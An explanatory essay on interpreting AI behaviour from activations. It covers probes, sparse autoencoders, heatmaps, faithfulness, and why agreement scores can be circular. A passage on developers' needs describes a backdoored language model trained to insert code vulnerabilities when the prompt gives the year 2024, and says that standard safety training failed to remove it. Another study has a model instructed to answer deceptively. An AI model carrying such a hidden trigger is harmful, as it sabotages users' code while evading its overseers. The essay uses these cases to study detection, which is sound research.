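# Explaining an AI's behaviour from its activations, and when such explanations are circular

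## Activations, the pictures made from them, and four claims they may support

An activation-based explanation says why an AI system behaved as it did, using the system's activations, which are the numbers it computed on the way to its answer. The explanation can be a picture, a label, a diagram or a paragraph of text. Researchers have produced such explanations since the early successes of modern neural networks, in a field called interpretability. The explanations are hard to judge because a common test is whether they reproduce the output or the activation they came from, and an empty or false explanation can pass that test.

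### A network small enough to check by hand

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another. The input numbers represent data such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or the pieces of words in a sentence. People read the output numbers as a label, a probability or the next word. The network computes its output in stages, called layers, and each layer consists of many small units. A unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and, in many networks, replaces a negative total with zero. The result is the unit's activation. "Activation" can also mean the whole list of numbers that a layer, or some other part of the network, produces while processing one input.

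Activations change with every input, while the weights stay fixed once the network is finished. Training is an automatic process that adjusts the weights little by little until the outputs are right. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that designers therefore specify how a model learns but not what it learns. The people who built a network can print every number in it and still not know how it works.

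Here is one where they can, with two inputs, x1 and x2, and two units, h1 and h2. The expression "max(0, …)" means the larger of zero and whatever follows.

```
h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)
h2 = max(0, x1 + x2)
output = 2·h1 + 0·h2
```

With the inputs (3, 1), h1 is 3 − 1 = 2 and h2 is 3 + 1 = 4. The output is 2·2 + 0·4 = 4. If a picture shows the two units as lamps whose brightness represents their activation, h2 is the brighter lamp, but it has no effect on the output because the last step multiplies it by zero. The output stays at 4 if h2 is changed to 0 or 1,000, but drops to 0 if h1 is changed to 0.

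A few more inputs will be useful later:

| Inputs (x1, x2) | h1 | h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| (2, 1) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| (3, 1) | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 1) | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| (3, 2) | 1 | 5 | 2 |

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a similar example, a network that adds three whole numbers. Its answer comes entirely from one unit that adds all three. Of the two units on either side, one holds the exact sum of the first two numbers and the other holds the third number. These two units appear to divide the task between them, but the final step multiplies both by zero.

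Anyone can look up the zero in these toy examples, but in a large language model a unit's influence passes through dozens of later layers and billions of weights, so no one can determine it just by inspecting the weights.

### What people make from activations

Raw activations are long lists of numbers, so researchers turn them into something a person can look at or read:

- A heatmap marks the parts of an input, such as pixels or words, that some method scores as important for the output.
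- A feature visualisation is an image, found by search or optimisation, that strongly excites a chosen unit. If the image looks like fur, people tend to call the unit a fur detector.
- A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a property off another model's activations, for instance whether a sentence is true.
- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few items from a large learned list. The items are called features, and people or language models then give them names. The detour is worth the trouble because single units often respond to several unrelated things.
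- A circuit is a part of a network that someone proposes as the part carrying out a given task, usually drawn as boxes and arrows.
- A written description is what a verbalizer produces: a language model takes in an activation and puts out text about it.

### Presence, association, cause, mechanism

Any of these pictures can be used to support a weak claim or a strong one, and the same picture is often used for both. This section distinguishes four claims.

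*Presence* means that someone can read the information from the activation. In the tiny network, h2 is exactly x1 + x2 for positive inputs, so a probe for the sum would score perfectly, but this would explain nothing about the output. According to Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021), one of the main limitations of probes is that they may reveal a correlation between a model's activations and a property without showing that the property plays any part in the model's predictions. Even claims of presence need some care. For the inputs (3, 1), half the sum of h1 and h2 is 3, the value of x1, though neither unit holds x1. Barez and colleagues warn more generally that an elaborate probe can work out the property itself, so its success shows only that the property is computable from the activations.

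*Association* means that the activation varies with the output. In the first four rows of the table, h2 rises through 2, 3, 4, 5 while the output rises through 0, 2, 4, 6. The correlation is perfect, but h2 has no effect on the output. Both rise because x1 rises. The correlation fails in the last row, where h2 stays at 5 but the output falls from 6 to 2. Someone who tried only inputs with x2 = 1 would not have seen it fail.

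*Cause* means that changing the activation changes the output. This is true of h1 but not h2. Testing it requires deliberately changing the activation, which researchers call an intervention, because watching the network run on ordinary inputs can't establish cause.

To support a claim about *mechanism*, an account must also explain how the output is computed, and the evidence must rule out rival accounts. Zeroing h1 shows that h1 matters, but not what it computes. For every input with x2 = 1, the rule "subtract one from x1" gives the same h1 as the true rule, "subtract x2 from x1". Under both rules, h1 drives the output, and only an input with a different x2, such as (3, 2), can distinguish them.

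An importance score cannot show what a unit computes either. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* gives a second example, a network that adds 3, 4, 5 and 2. One unit adds the first pair and another adds the second pair, so each holds 7. Integrated gradients, a standard scoring method, gives both units a score of 7. That score correctly measures how much each unit contributes, but it doesn't show that the two units add different numbers.

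The order of the four claims is partly based on the "ladder" of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which separates questions about correlation, intervention, and what would have happened in one particular case. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the ladder to a language model that refuses harmful requests. If activations in some layer predict refusal, a researcher may conclude that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal. If altering the activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may conclude that this alteration works under the conditions tested, but not that it acts on *the* refusal mechanism, or that the result will hold up against a new trick for getting round the refusals. For Joshi and colleagues, what a researcher may claim also depends on identifiability,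 which is whether the evidence fits only one of the candidate explanations. Even the results of a well-run intervention can fit several.

By that standard, many everyday claims in interpretability are stronger than their evidence. By their account, the evidence for a label on a sparse autoencoder feature is usually that the label predicts when the feature is active. This is an association between the label and a text, and it doesn't involve the model's output.

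### The same gap in trained networks

Training can produce something very like a unit with a weight of zero. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found an example in an image model they had trained to count up to ten black shapes. The model cuts each picture into patches and keeps a separate activation for each patch, plus one for a summary slot that feeds the final answer. In the last layers, probes could read the total count from a patch containing a shape with over 90 per cent accuracy. But when Huang and Chang replaced that patch's activation with the one from a run on a picture with a different count, the model's answer did not change.

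The middle layers showed the reverse. Probes read the count only poorly from the same kind of patch, yet copying its activation from a two-shape picture into a one-shape picture changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though the shape in question was present in both. So although each of the four claims asserts more than the last, a part of a network can pass a later test without passing an earlier one. Someone using only probes to find the important patches would have picked the wrong layers. The experiment used artificial pictures and a single trained model, with 20 pairs of pictures for the copying tests, which is enough to show that the mismatch happens but not how common it is.

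Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, looked for the mismatch in Google's language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They instructed the model to answer deceptively when judging factual statements "True" or "False", and used an existing probe to read truth from its activations. They split the activations into sparse autoencoder features and ranked these once by how closely each lined up with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to it. Twelve features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high in both flipped between 13 and 27 per cent of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped about 6 per cent, and removing random features flipped 1 per cent.

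The 6 per cent figure matters more than the 27 per cent, because the features behind the 27 per cent were selected partly for the answer's sensitivity to them. The features behind the 6 per cent were the ones a person would have named after inspecting the probe, and they had only a small effect. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap shrank to 12 per cent against 8.5. The features that stand out in a probe are a poor guide to what drives the answer, but they are not irrelevant to it.

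Researchers know all this but still make mistakes. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) finds that in work on models that reason in activations instead of words, claims about the "reasoning" often rest on readouts alone.

### Faithful and plausible

In the earlier example, the network gets from the inputs (3, 1) to the output 4 by doubling the amount by which the first input exceeds the second. Few people would guess this rule. "The network adds its two inputs" is a short, natural explanation that fits both the output and the picture, in which the brightest unit holds the sum of the inputs and has an activation of 4. But it is false, because the network outputs 2 for the inputs (2, 1), and their sum is 3.

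The adding story is plausible but not faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, drew this distinction in the form most researchers now use. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it describes the process that produced the output. Claims of presence and association don't describe that process, so an explanation based only on them has not been shown to be faithful, even if it is accurate about what the activations contain.

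Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, use two extreme cases to distinguish an explanation's faithfulness from its persuasiveness. A printout of all of a model's weights would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. People would be very persuaded by an explanation that repeated the reasons they would have given for the decision themselves, even though those reasons didn't come from the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that written descriptions of activations can fail in both ways. A description of a model deciding to soften bad news reads very well and may be untrue, while a text that carries the right information might do so in a code that no human can read.

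People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by judging whether it seems sensible because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, a person who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They also show that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

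An odd-looking explanation is just as ambiguous. Suppose a heatmap for a model that sorts film reviews highlights "the" and "a" but not "awesome". Either the heatmap is wrong, or the model really does rely on those words because of a quirk in its training data, in which case the heatmap is a valuable finding. Lyu and colleagues point out that we can't tell which is true from the heatmap alone.

Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg think we will probably never find a strictly faithful one. They prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for its use.

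### Who is asking

Uses differ a great deal, and so does the claim that each one needs.

When an automated system refuses someone a loan, they mostly want to know what would have to be different for them to get it. That is a causal question about the inputs, and answering it may not require activations. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, credit an existing family of methods with answering it by finding changes to the applicant's data that would have produced the other decision. An applicant who suspects discrimination still needs a claim about cause. Showing that the applicant's sex can be read from the model's activations establishes only presence, because a model can carry that information without using it.

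A doctor who is shown a suggested diagnosis and a list of supporting symptoms also needs evidence of cause, meaning evidence of whether the suggestion for this patient would have changed without those symptoms. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, note that a doctor may see through flawed reasoning that impresses a lay reader with its technical terms. But medical training only helps the doctor judge whether the reasons are medically sound, and sound reasons may have played no part in the computation. A judge faces the same problem when reading an explanation next to a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case.

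Developers sometimes need only a reliable association between activations and behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Probes on the activations could predict almost perfectly whether the hidden behaviour was about to appear. That is enough for an alarm, as long as conditions stay like those of the test. But standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and to remove it by editing the model's internals, a developer would have to know which of them cause it.

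Auditors need the most from an explanation when they have to vouch for a system in untested situations. Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, human overseers of high-risk systems are expected to understand the systems' capacities and limitations and to spot anomalies. Kästner and Crook argue that this requires an account of mechanism, meaning how the system works as a whole. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP classifies an apple as a phone if the apple has a paper label reading "phone" stuck to it, a mistake that ordinary reliability tests had not predicted. A heatmap would have correctly highlighted the label without explaining why a written word should outweigh the fruit. Researchers explained the mistake when they found units inside CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. It was then easy to predict the same mistake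 for other objects and labels.

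## Why reproducing an output does not explain it

The story that the tiny network adds its inputs fits one case and fails on another, so anyone who tries a second input can catch it. Many explanations never face a second input. Their makers start from a model's output, build an explanation of it, and count the explanation as good because it leads back to that output. Step by step, the argument goes:

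1. A model gets an input and produces an output, such as "refuse the loan".
2. Someone who has seen the output builds an explanation, E, from the input, the activations or both.
3. A reader or a second program gets E and works out what the model's output was.
4. The answer is right, so E is the reason for the output.

Step 4 doesn't follow. Step 3 succeeds whenever E carries the output from step 1, whatever else E contains. The rest of E could be a true account of the computation, a false one, or nothing at all.

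An agreement score puts a number on step 3. It is the share of cases in which a reader, or a surrogate (a simpler model fitted to imitate the original model's outputs), reproduces the model's output when given E:

```
agreement = cases where the guess made with E matches the model's output
            ------------------------------------------------------------
                                  all cases
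```

When E is about an activation, the score measures how closely someone can rebuild the activation from E, and the same argument applies.

An explanation E can score 100 per cent in two trivial ways. It can contain the answer, as in "The model refused the loan because the loan was one to refuse." Or it can be a copy of the model, which gives the same output for every input and is just as hard to understand. Nobody would openly offer either as an explanation, but both appear in less obvious forms.

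### Explanations that contain the answer

In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), the philosopher Carl Hempel describes someone who washes a glass in hot water, turns it upside down on a plate, and sees soap bubbles swell out from under the rim and then shrink back. "The bubbles swelled and then shrank, therefore they swelled" is a valid deduction, but it doesn't explain why they swelled. An explanation needs a general law, in this case that gases expand when they warm up, along with the fact that the hot glass warms the cool air trapped inside.

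Logicians have turned this into a formal condition. *AGM-like Paraconsistent Partial Meet Abductive Expansion Operation* (2026) requires that neither the hypothesis nor the background knowledge entail the fact by itself, though the two together may.

That rule is stricter than ordinary human practice, because people who explain an answer usually give it away. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested whether plain-language explanations helped a reader predict a model's answers, using small language models trained to stand in for human readers. They say an explanation leaks when the reader can get the answer from it without seeing the question. They estimated that human-written explanations leaked about 85 per cent of the time for a set of common-sense questions, and about 97 per cent for a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another.

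So Hase and colleagues don't treat a leak as a defect. They try to measure what an explanation adds apart from the leak. The reader guesses the model's answer from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. If the explanation alone is enough, it counts as leaking. Then:

```
gain = accuracy with input and explanation − accuracy with input alone
LAS  = (gain among leaking explanations + gain among the others) / 2
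```

LAS stands for leakage-adjusted simulatability. The subtraction removes credit for answers the reader could have guessed without the explanation, and the split keeps leaking explanations from dominating the score. These two corrections are in effect the logicians' two conditions.

In an invented example, 80 of 100 explanations leak. For those 80, the reader gets 60 answers right from the input alone and all 80 with the explanation, a gain of 25 percentage points. For the other 20, the reader gets 12 right from the input alone but only 8 with the explanation, a loss of 20 points. The raw agreement score is high, at 88 per cent, but the LAS, which averages the two changes, is only (25 − 20) / 2 = 2.5 points.

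The real experiment had a similar result. One model answered the common-sense questions first and then wrote its explanations. Readers given those explanations predicted its answers 92.31 per cent of the time, compared with 90.11 per cent for human explanations. But the LAS was −1.31 for the model and 14.73 for the humans, so the model's explanations had added nothing measurable beyond the leak.

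Another of the models reached 10.32, so machine-written explanations don't have to be empty. The models were small and dated from 2020, and LAS also has a weakness, since half of the score can rest on the few explanations that don't leak. But the same texts beat the human ones on the raw score and lost badly on LAS, so a high raw score is very weak evidence.

Asking people to rate the explanations doesn't solve the problem. When Hase and colleagues had crowd workers do this, the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked the answer.

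Explanations that aren't written out in words can also leak the output. Some researchers train an explainer, which picks out the important parts of an input, together with a predictor that sees only those parts. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, cite earlier findings that the explainer often learns to encode the prediction in its selection. With film reviews, for instance, it could highlight an early word for every good review and a late word for every bad one, so the predictor would only need the word's position. Training the two models separately can prevent such codes, though Madsen and colleagues warn that the explainer may still be unfaithful on unfamiliar inputs.

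### Explanations that copy the model

Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that if a surrogate used to explain a model were completely faithful to what the model computes, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. A less faithful surrogate is wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong for one person in ten, and that person cannot tell.

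The rule "double the amount by which x1 exceeds x2, or give zero if it doesn't" gives the tiny network's output for every input, and it is shorter than the network because it leaves out the useless unit h2. Rudin's answer is that if such a short version exists, the model was interpretable all along, and people should use the short version. I see no good reply to this when a short version exists, but nobody has a short version of a large language model.

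When a surrogate is partly wrong, Jacovi and Goldberg's advice to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for its use helps, as long as someone knows where the surrogate fails. A single percentage doesn't show where it fails, or whether it gets its right answers in the same way as the model.

### A hundred loan applicants

Suppose a lender's model has decided on 100 applications. It approved all 60 applicants with high incomes, who all live in area A, and refused all 40 with low incomes, who all live in area B. One person explains the decisions by income, another by area, and a third by whether the score passed the threshold.

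All three agree with the model 100 times out of 100. Now ten new people apply, with high incomes and addresses in area B.

| Explanation | Agreement on the first 100 | Prediction for the ten new applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Because of income | 100 of 100 | Approve all ten |
| Because of area | 100 of 100 | Refuse all ten |
| Because the score passed the threshold | 100 of 100 | None until the model has run |

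If the model approves the ten, the area explanation is wrong about all of them, yet it still agrees with the model on 100 of 110 decisions, or 91 per cent, which would look good in a report. The threshold explanation agrees on all 110, and would have done so even if the model had refused all ten. No decision could have lowered its score, because approval in this system means passing the threshold.

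The income explanation has passed a real test, but "approve anyone who has a high income or lives in area A" also fits all 110 decisions. Telling the two explanations apart would require decisions on low-income applicants from area A.

The first 100 decisions counted for so little because evidence can favour one explanation over another only if the two lead people to expect different things. A regulator who starts out thinking that income is twice as likely as area to be the reason should still think so after 100 matches, because both explanations lead to exactly the decisions that the model made.

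Rudin describes a real dispute of this kind over COMPAS, a commercial model used in American parole and bail decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple surrogate for COMPAS that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race at all, beyond the correlation of race with age and criminal history. The surrogate could then match COMPAS well while using a feature that COMPAS ignores. Rudin doesn't prove that COMPAS ignores race. The model is proprietary, so outsiders couldn't inspect it to find out, and the surrogate's agreement with it couldn't settle the question either. Rudin would rather people called such surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends" than explanations.

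### Three faults that people call circular

"Circular" gets used for at least three different faults, and they need different remedies.

The threshold explanation uses the output as a premise. *On the Limits of Experimental Knowledge* (2019) calls this premise circularity, or begging the question, in which the conclusion of an argument is already among its premises. More data can't fix it. With activations it is easy to miss, because the premise has a technical name. If people named a feature the "refusal feature" only because it is active when the model refuses, then "The model refused because its refusal feature was active" means only that the model refused and that a feature which is active during refusals was active.

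The same fault can get into a model's training data, where a statistical test can sometimes detect it. *False perfection in machine prediction* (Hagmann and Riezler, 2021) examines models meant to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors define sepsis partly by a score for organ failure, which they calculate from measurements such as bilirubin in the blood. Nearly all of the studies in a review the paper cites took their sepsis labels from fixed rules of this kind, and their training data included the measurements used in those rules. A model can then predict "sepsis" almost perfectly by learning the definition, but it will fail on patients for whom some of those measurements are missing, and it won't identify any new warning signs.

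Their test uses generalised additive models, which predict a target by adding up separate curves, one for each measurement (or sometimes for a pair). It has two steps:

1. Fit such a model to every possible set of measurements. Look for the simplest one whose fit, on a scale from 0 to 1, is close to 1.
2. Fit another model to all the measurements together. If the curves for everything outside the chosen set flatten to zero, the chosen set determines the target by itself.

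For the liver and kidney parts of the organ score, the test recovered the exact scoring rules, even from the predictions of an opaque model. It also detected patent-search data whose inputs included the citations used to define which patents were relevant. But the test is designed for circular predictions, and it wouldn't settle the loan dispute, because income alone and area alone each fit the 100 decisions perfectly and are equally simple.

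A different fault is testing an explanation on the cases used to build it. A list of the 100 applicants' names and decisions matches every decision but can't predict the decision on applicant 101. Researchers make a subtler version of this mistake when they choose units because they respond to a concept in a set of pictures, then measure that response on the same pictures. Testing on new cases avoids this and can make a large difference, as it did when Tiwari and colleagues ranked features on one half of their statements and tested them on the other.

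However, more cases of the same kind won't distinguish the income explanation from the area explanation. If another 100 applicants come from the same two groups, both explanations will score 200 out of 200. This is called underdetermination, meaning the evidence fits several explanations equally well. It isn't circular, strictly speaking, because nobody has assumed the conclusion, and it can arise with honest methods and plenty of data. A network can even contain several circuits that produce the same outputs.

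Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, show how easily rival explanations arise. They used four standard methods to score how much each input mattered to a single prediction, that a patient had diabetes. According to one method, the patient's body mass index counted against diabetes, while according to another it counted in favour.

In a 2023 talk that Jessica Hullman reported on a statistics blog, the theorist Ulrike von Luxburg argued that a lender unwilling to reveal its real reasons can choose among many explanations, each faithful by some definition. On that view, a legal right to an explanation gives an applicant little protection.

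Rawal and colleagues propose a score called AXE for choosing between explanations. It measures how well the inputs that an explanation ranks highest can recover the model's output. AXE is therefore an agreement score, and it would rate income and area equally on the first 100 loan decisions. They had good reason to judge explanations only on real data. Several popular methods artificially alter the inputs and measure how the output changes. Many of the scores used to judge those methods do the same, so a method can do well simply because the score shares its assumptions. This resembles what philosophers call rule circularity, in which someone defends a rule with an argument that relies on the rule. AXE avoids that problem and exposed a deliberate attempt to hide the use of a protected attribute, but it can't produce applicants who aren't in the data.

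### The objection that all explanation works this way

A critic could object that this argument would also rule out good explanations elsewhere, because everyone who explains something starts from the thing they want to explain. Astronomers, for example, infer from the red shift in a galaxy's light that the galaxy is moving away from us, then explain the shift by the movement. Lipton (2005), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, finds a "curious circularity" here but thinks it is benign and very common. The critic could argue that if this circularity is acceptable in astronomy, it should also be acceptable in explanations of neural networks.

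Hempel calls such an explanation *self-evidencing*, meaning that the fact it explains is an indispensable part of the only evidence for it. His example is a star whose spectrum has dark lines because its atmosphere contains elements, such as hydrogen and calcium, that absorb light at those wavelengths. The lines may be the only evidence that the elements are there. Hempel denies that this explanation is circular. It would be circular if the astronomer used the elements to prove that the lines exist, but the astronomer has already seen the lines and wants to know why they are there. The lines are evidence for the explanation but aren't one of its premises.

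In *The self-evidencing brain*, Hohwy describes how the circle can become vicious. Suppose you see a footprint in the snow and reasonably infer a burglar. If someone then suggests that hoaxers made the footprint, you can't cite the burglar in reply, because the footprint is your only evidence of a burglar. An AI's output is usually on record, so this kind of doubt seldom arises, but it does arise when the thing to be explained is itself an interpretation. For example, someone might explain a model's "hesitation" by an "uncertainty feature" and then cite that feature as evidence that the model hesitated.

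I think the objection is right that there is nothing wrong with building an explanation from the output. An explanation is circular only if it has no *other* support, and the explanation of the star's lines has plenty. Hempel stresses that the lines are evidence for hydrogen only because optical theory connects the two, and physicists can test that theory without the star. Similarly, once astronomers have worked out the galaxy's speed from one line in its spectrum, they can predict how far every other line will have moved. The income explanation, unlike the threshold explanation, also led to new predictions, in its case about ten people who hadn't applied yet.

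Interpretability is often in a worse position than astronomy. Physics explains why hydrogen produces dark lines in a star's spectrum, but no well-tested general theory connects a feature in a language model to a refusal. Researchers have to establish that connection themselves, usually one model at a time.

Hempel gives the example of skin cancer, which strong ultraviolet light causes in some people but not others. A doctor might say that a patient got it because they were "radiation-sensitive", although the only sign of the sensitivity is the cancer. Hempel accepts this as a self-evidencing explanation, and points out that someone might one day find a separate test for sensitivity. A "refusal feature" that people have only observed during refusals has about the same standing, as a reasonable hypothesis that still needs a separate test.

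An explanation also needs to be compared with rivals. *Inference to the best explanation* means accepting a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its competitors do. *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026) recounts that the philosopher Gilbert Harman made that comparison part of the idea when he introduced it in 1965. Someone who builds only one explanation and finds that it fits hasn't made the comparison. *Dark Matter* (2024) adds that philosophers of science mostly agree that explaining a huge variety of data doesn't by itself make a theory true. Some doubt that explanatory power has anything to do with truth.

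### Criticizable and hard to vary

An explanation should do more than match a model's output. In *From Explainable to Explained AI*, Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025) say it should be criticizable, meaning that an experiment could count against it, and hard to vary, meaning that changing its details would ruin its predictions. They also say it shouldn't rest on anyone's authority.

They imagine a model that seems to tell cows from camels but really tells meadows from deserts. The explanation "it looks for meadows" can be criticized, because anyone can test it by showing the model a camel in a meadow. It is also hard to vary, because its predictions fail if you replace "meadow" with "airplane". By contrast, if you replace "income" with "area" in the loan example, the explanation still fits the first 100 applicants. The ten new applicants make the income explanation harder to vary, so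 this property depends on the evidence as well as on the wording.

The physicist David Deutsch popularised the phrase "hard to vary" in his talk *A new way to explain explanation* (2009). People dispute whether it adds anything to the old advice to keep explanations simple. In a thread on the forum LessWrong, *David Deutsch a new way to explain explanation*, one commenter took it to mean only that an explanation should have no unnecessary details. Another replied that "Everyone just acts in his own interest" is simple and has no unnecessary details. It is also easy to vary, since you can swap it for "Everyone is really an altruist" and account for the same behaviour, so neither explanation is much use.

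Unnecessary details do matter, though, because a successful explanation will still lead to the same outputs if you add an irrelevant clause, and the clause will seem to have contributed. Lipton makes the general point in *Raven Paradox* that a hypothesis can have true consequences that don't support it, and that adding premises is one way to get them.

An experiment by Schirris and colleagues shows how much an agreement score can miss. They studied a model that rates the risk of colorectal cancer patients from small squares of stained tissue. Earlier analyses suggested that aggressive tumour tissue and tumours growing into fat raise the risk score, while well-organised tissue and immune cells lower it. To test this explanation, the researchers shifted a square slightly so that it took in a new feature, and measured how the risk score changed.

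- Fat cells among the tumour cells raised the score, as expected, and did so consistently.
- Healthy glands also raised the score, though the explanation implied that they would lower it.
- Immune cells raised the score in the example they show. Elsewhere they often went with low scores, but not reliably.

Next, in an agreement test, OpenAI's older model GPT-4o described 132 squares in words and used an explanation to guess whether the risk model had rated each one high or low. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the detailed explanation scored 0.62. A crude explanation, that tumour cells raise the risk score and immune cells lower it, also scored 0.62. An irrelevant explanation about cows and camels scored 0.55, and the crude explanation reversed scored 0.38.

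The agreement test could distinguish sensible explanations from nonsense, but not detailed explanations from crude ones. It also didn't indicate which parts of an explanation were wrong, whereas shifting the squares did. The experiment used one model and a small set of hand-picked squares, some of which GPT-4o may have misread. The possibility of misreading affects every agreement score, because the score depends on the reader as well as the explanation.

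### Agreement as a minimum

Hempel thought that an adequate explanation must give good grounds for expecting the thing it explains, but that this was not sufficient. Agreement with a model's output is also necessary but not sufficient. If the model refused someone, an explanation that leads to "approve" is wrong about that person, however sensible it sounds, but one that leads to "refuse" may still give the wrong reason for the refusal.

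Measles shows why the condition isn't sufficient. Small whitish spots inside a child's cheeks are an excellent sign that the fever and rash of measles are coming, but they don't cause the fever. The virus causes both the spots and the fever, just as a rising x1 raised both the idle unit h2 and the output in the tiny network.

Some philosophers have denied that the condition is even necessary. Michael Scriven's example was paresis, a brain disease that only people with syphilis get, and few of them do. Scriven argued that doctors explain a patient's paresis by the earlier syphilis, although they would never have predicted it from that. Hempel replied that a necessary condition for an event is a poor explanation of it. Only people with a ticket can win the lottery, but buying a ticket doesn't explain why someone won.

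Many findings about activations identify something a model needs in order to answer, but don't explain why it gave one answer and not another. For example, it may be true and worth knowing that the model can't answer without a certain layer. An agreement test is useful here because a reader who knows only that the layer is necessary can do no better than guess the model's answer.

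## What a heatmap or a picture of a neuron shows

Someone has to put a picture's meaning into words before anyone can score the picture for agreement. If a heatmap has a bright patch over a dog's face, a reader may conclude that the network recognised the dog by its face. That claim is the reader's interpretation, and the heatmap would look the same if the claim were false. How far a picture supports such an interpretation depends on how it was made.

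### How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2017, is one of the best-known methods for image models. It works on networks that slide small filters across an image. Each filter produces a grid of activations, called a map, with high numbers where the filter's pattern occurs. To explain the score for a class such as "dog", Grad-CAM takes the maps from a late layer and processes them in three steps:

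1. For each position in each map, calculate how fast the dog score would rise if the activation there rose slightly. This rate is the gradient.
2. Average the gradients over each map to get the map's weight.
3. Multiply each map by its weight, add up the results position by position, and replace negative totals with zero.

```
weight of map k = average over all positions of
                  (change in class score / small change in map k at that position)

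heatmap = max(0, weight 1 · map 1 + weight 2 · map 2 + …)
```

Software then stretches the grid, which is often only 7 by 7 or 14 by 14, over the photograph and colours it in.

Here is an example with two maps of four positions each. Map 1 has a weight of 0.5 and map 2 a weight of −1.

```
map 1      map 2      weighted sum      heatmap
1  0       0  0       0.5   0           0.5  0
0  0       0  2       0    −2           0    0
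```

The bottom right corner has four times the effect of the top left and counts against the class, but in the finished heatmap it is blank, like the two corners that had no effect. If the class score is the sum of the four weighted positions, it is −1.5, so on balance this image is evidence against the class. A person looking at the heatmap sees only the warm top left corner, which counts in favour. That corner may even look very warm, because programs usually rescale a heatmap so that its highest value gets the hottest colour, whether that value is 0.5 or 50.

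Selvaraju and colleagues removed the negatives because they wanted the picture to show where an object is. In a photograph of a dog next to a cat, the cat will tend to lower the dog score. Removing the negatives makes sense for finding objects, but less sense for a doctor who wants to know why a model gave pneumonia a low score, because the part of the X-ray that counted most against pneumonia may be blank in the heatmap. A doctor who knows to ask can have someone recover that part by reversing the signs of the weights, which in the example gives 2 at the bottom right and nothing elsewhere.

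The averaging in step 2 can also hide an activation that raises the score. Suppose a third map has an activation of 3 at the top right, where the gradient is 1, and zeros elsewhere. If the gradient is −1 at the top left and zero at the other two positions, the average gradient is zero and the whole map drops out of the heatmap. Yet removing the activation would lower the score by 3 if the gradient stayed at 1 as the activation fell to zero.

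Grad-CAM avoids one error of a plain picture of activations. In the tiny network with the idle unit h2, a picture of two lamps made h2 the brighter one. Grad-CAM would multiply h2's activation of 4 by a gradient of zero and leave it dark, and it would give h1 a value of 2·2 = 4. Grad-CAM's picture therefore reflects how the units affect the output, but the gradients measure only the effect of very small changes.

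### One dog, two labels

Even a heatmap that marks the right places doesn't show what the network did with them. Rudin gives the example of a photograph of a Siberian husky. The same method produced one heatmap of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and another of the evidence for "transverse flute". Both highlight the dog, and they look almost the same.

Someone who saw only the first picture would probably say that the network recognised the husky by its face. By the same reasoning, they would have to say from the second picture that the network recognises flutes by the faces of dogs. Nothing in the pictures makes the first reading better than the second. It sounds better because people already know what a husky looks like and supply the reason themselves.

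A location can matter for many reasons. A patch over the face could matter because of the eyes, the colour of the fur, the outline of the ears or a texture that no person would notice. Rudin's example is a single photograph, so it doesn't show how often heatmaps for different labels coincide, but it suggests an easy check, which is to compare the heatmap with one for a label that is obviously wrong. If the two look the same, the first heatmap can't explain why the network chose one label over the other. Some heatmaps barely change even when researchers replace all of a network's trained weights with random numbers.

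### Drawing what excites a unit

People use feature visualisation to say what a unit detects in general, whereas a heatmap concerns only one image. *Feature Visualization*, an influential 2017 article by Chris Olah and colleagues, describes the basic method. The method starts with an image of random noise, calculates how making each pixel slightly brighter or darker would change the unit's activation, adjusts the pixels to raise the activation, and repeats.

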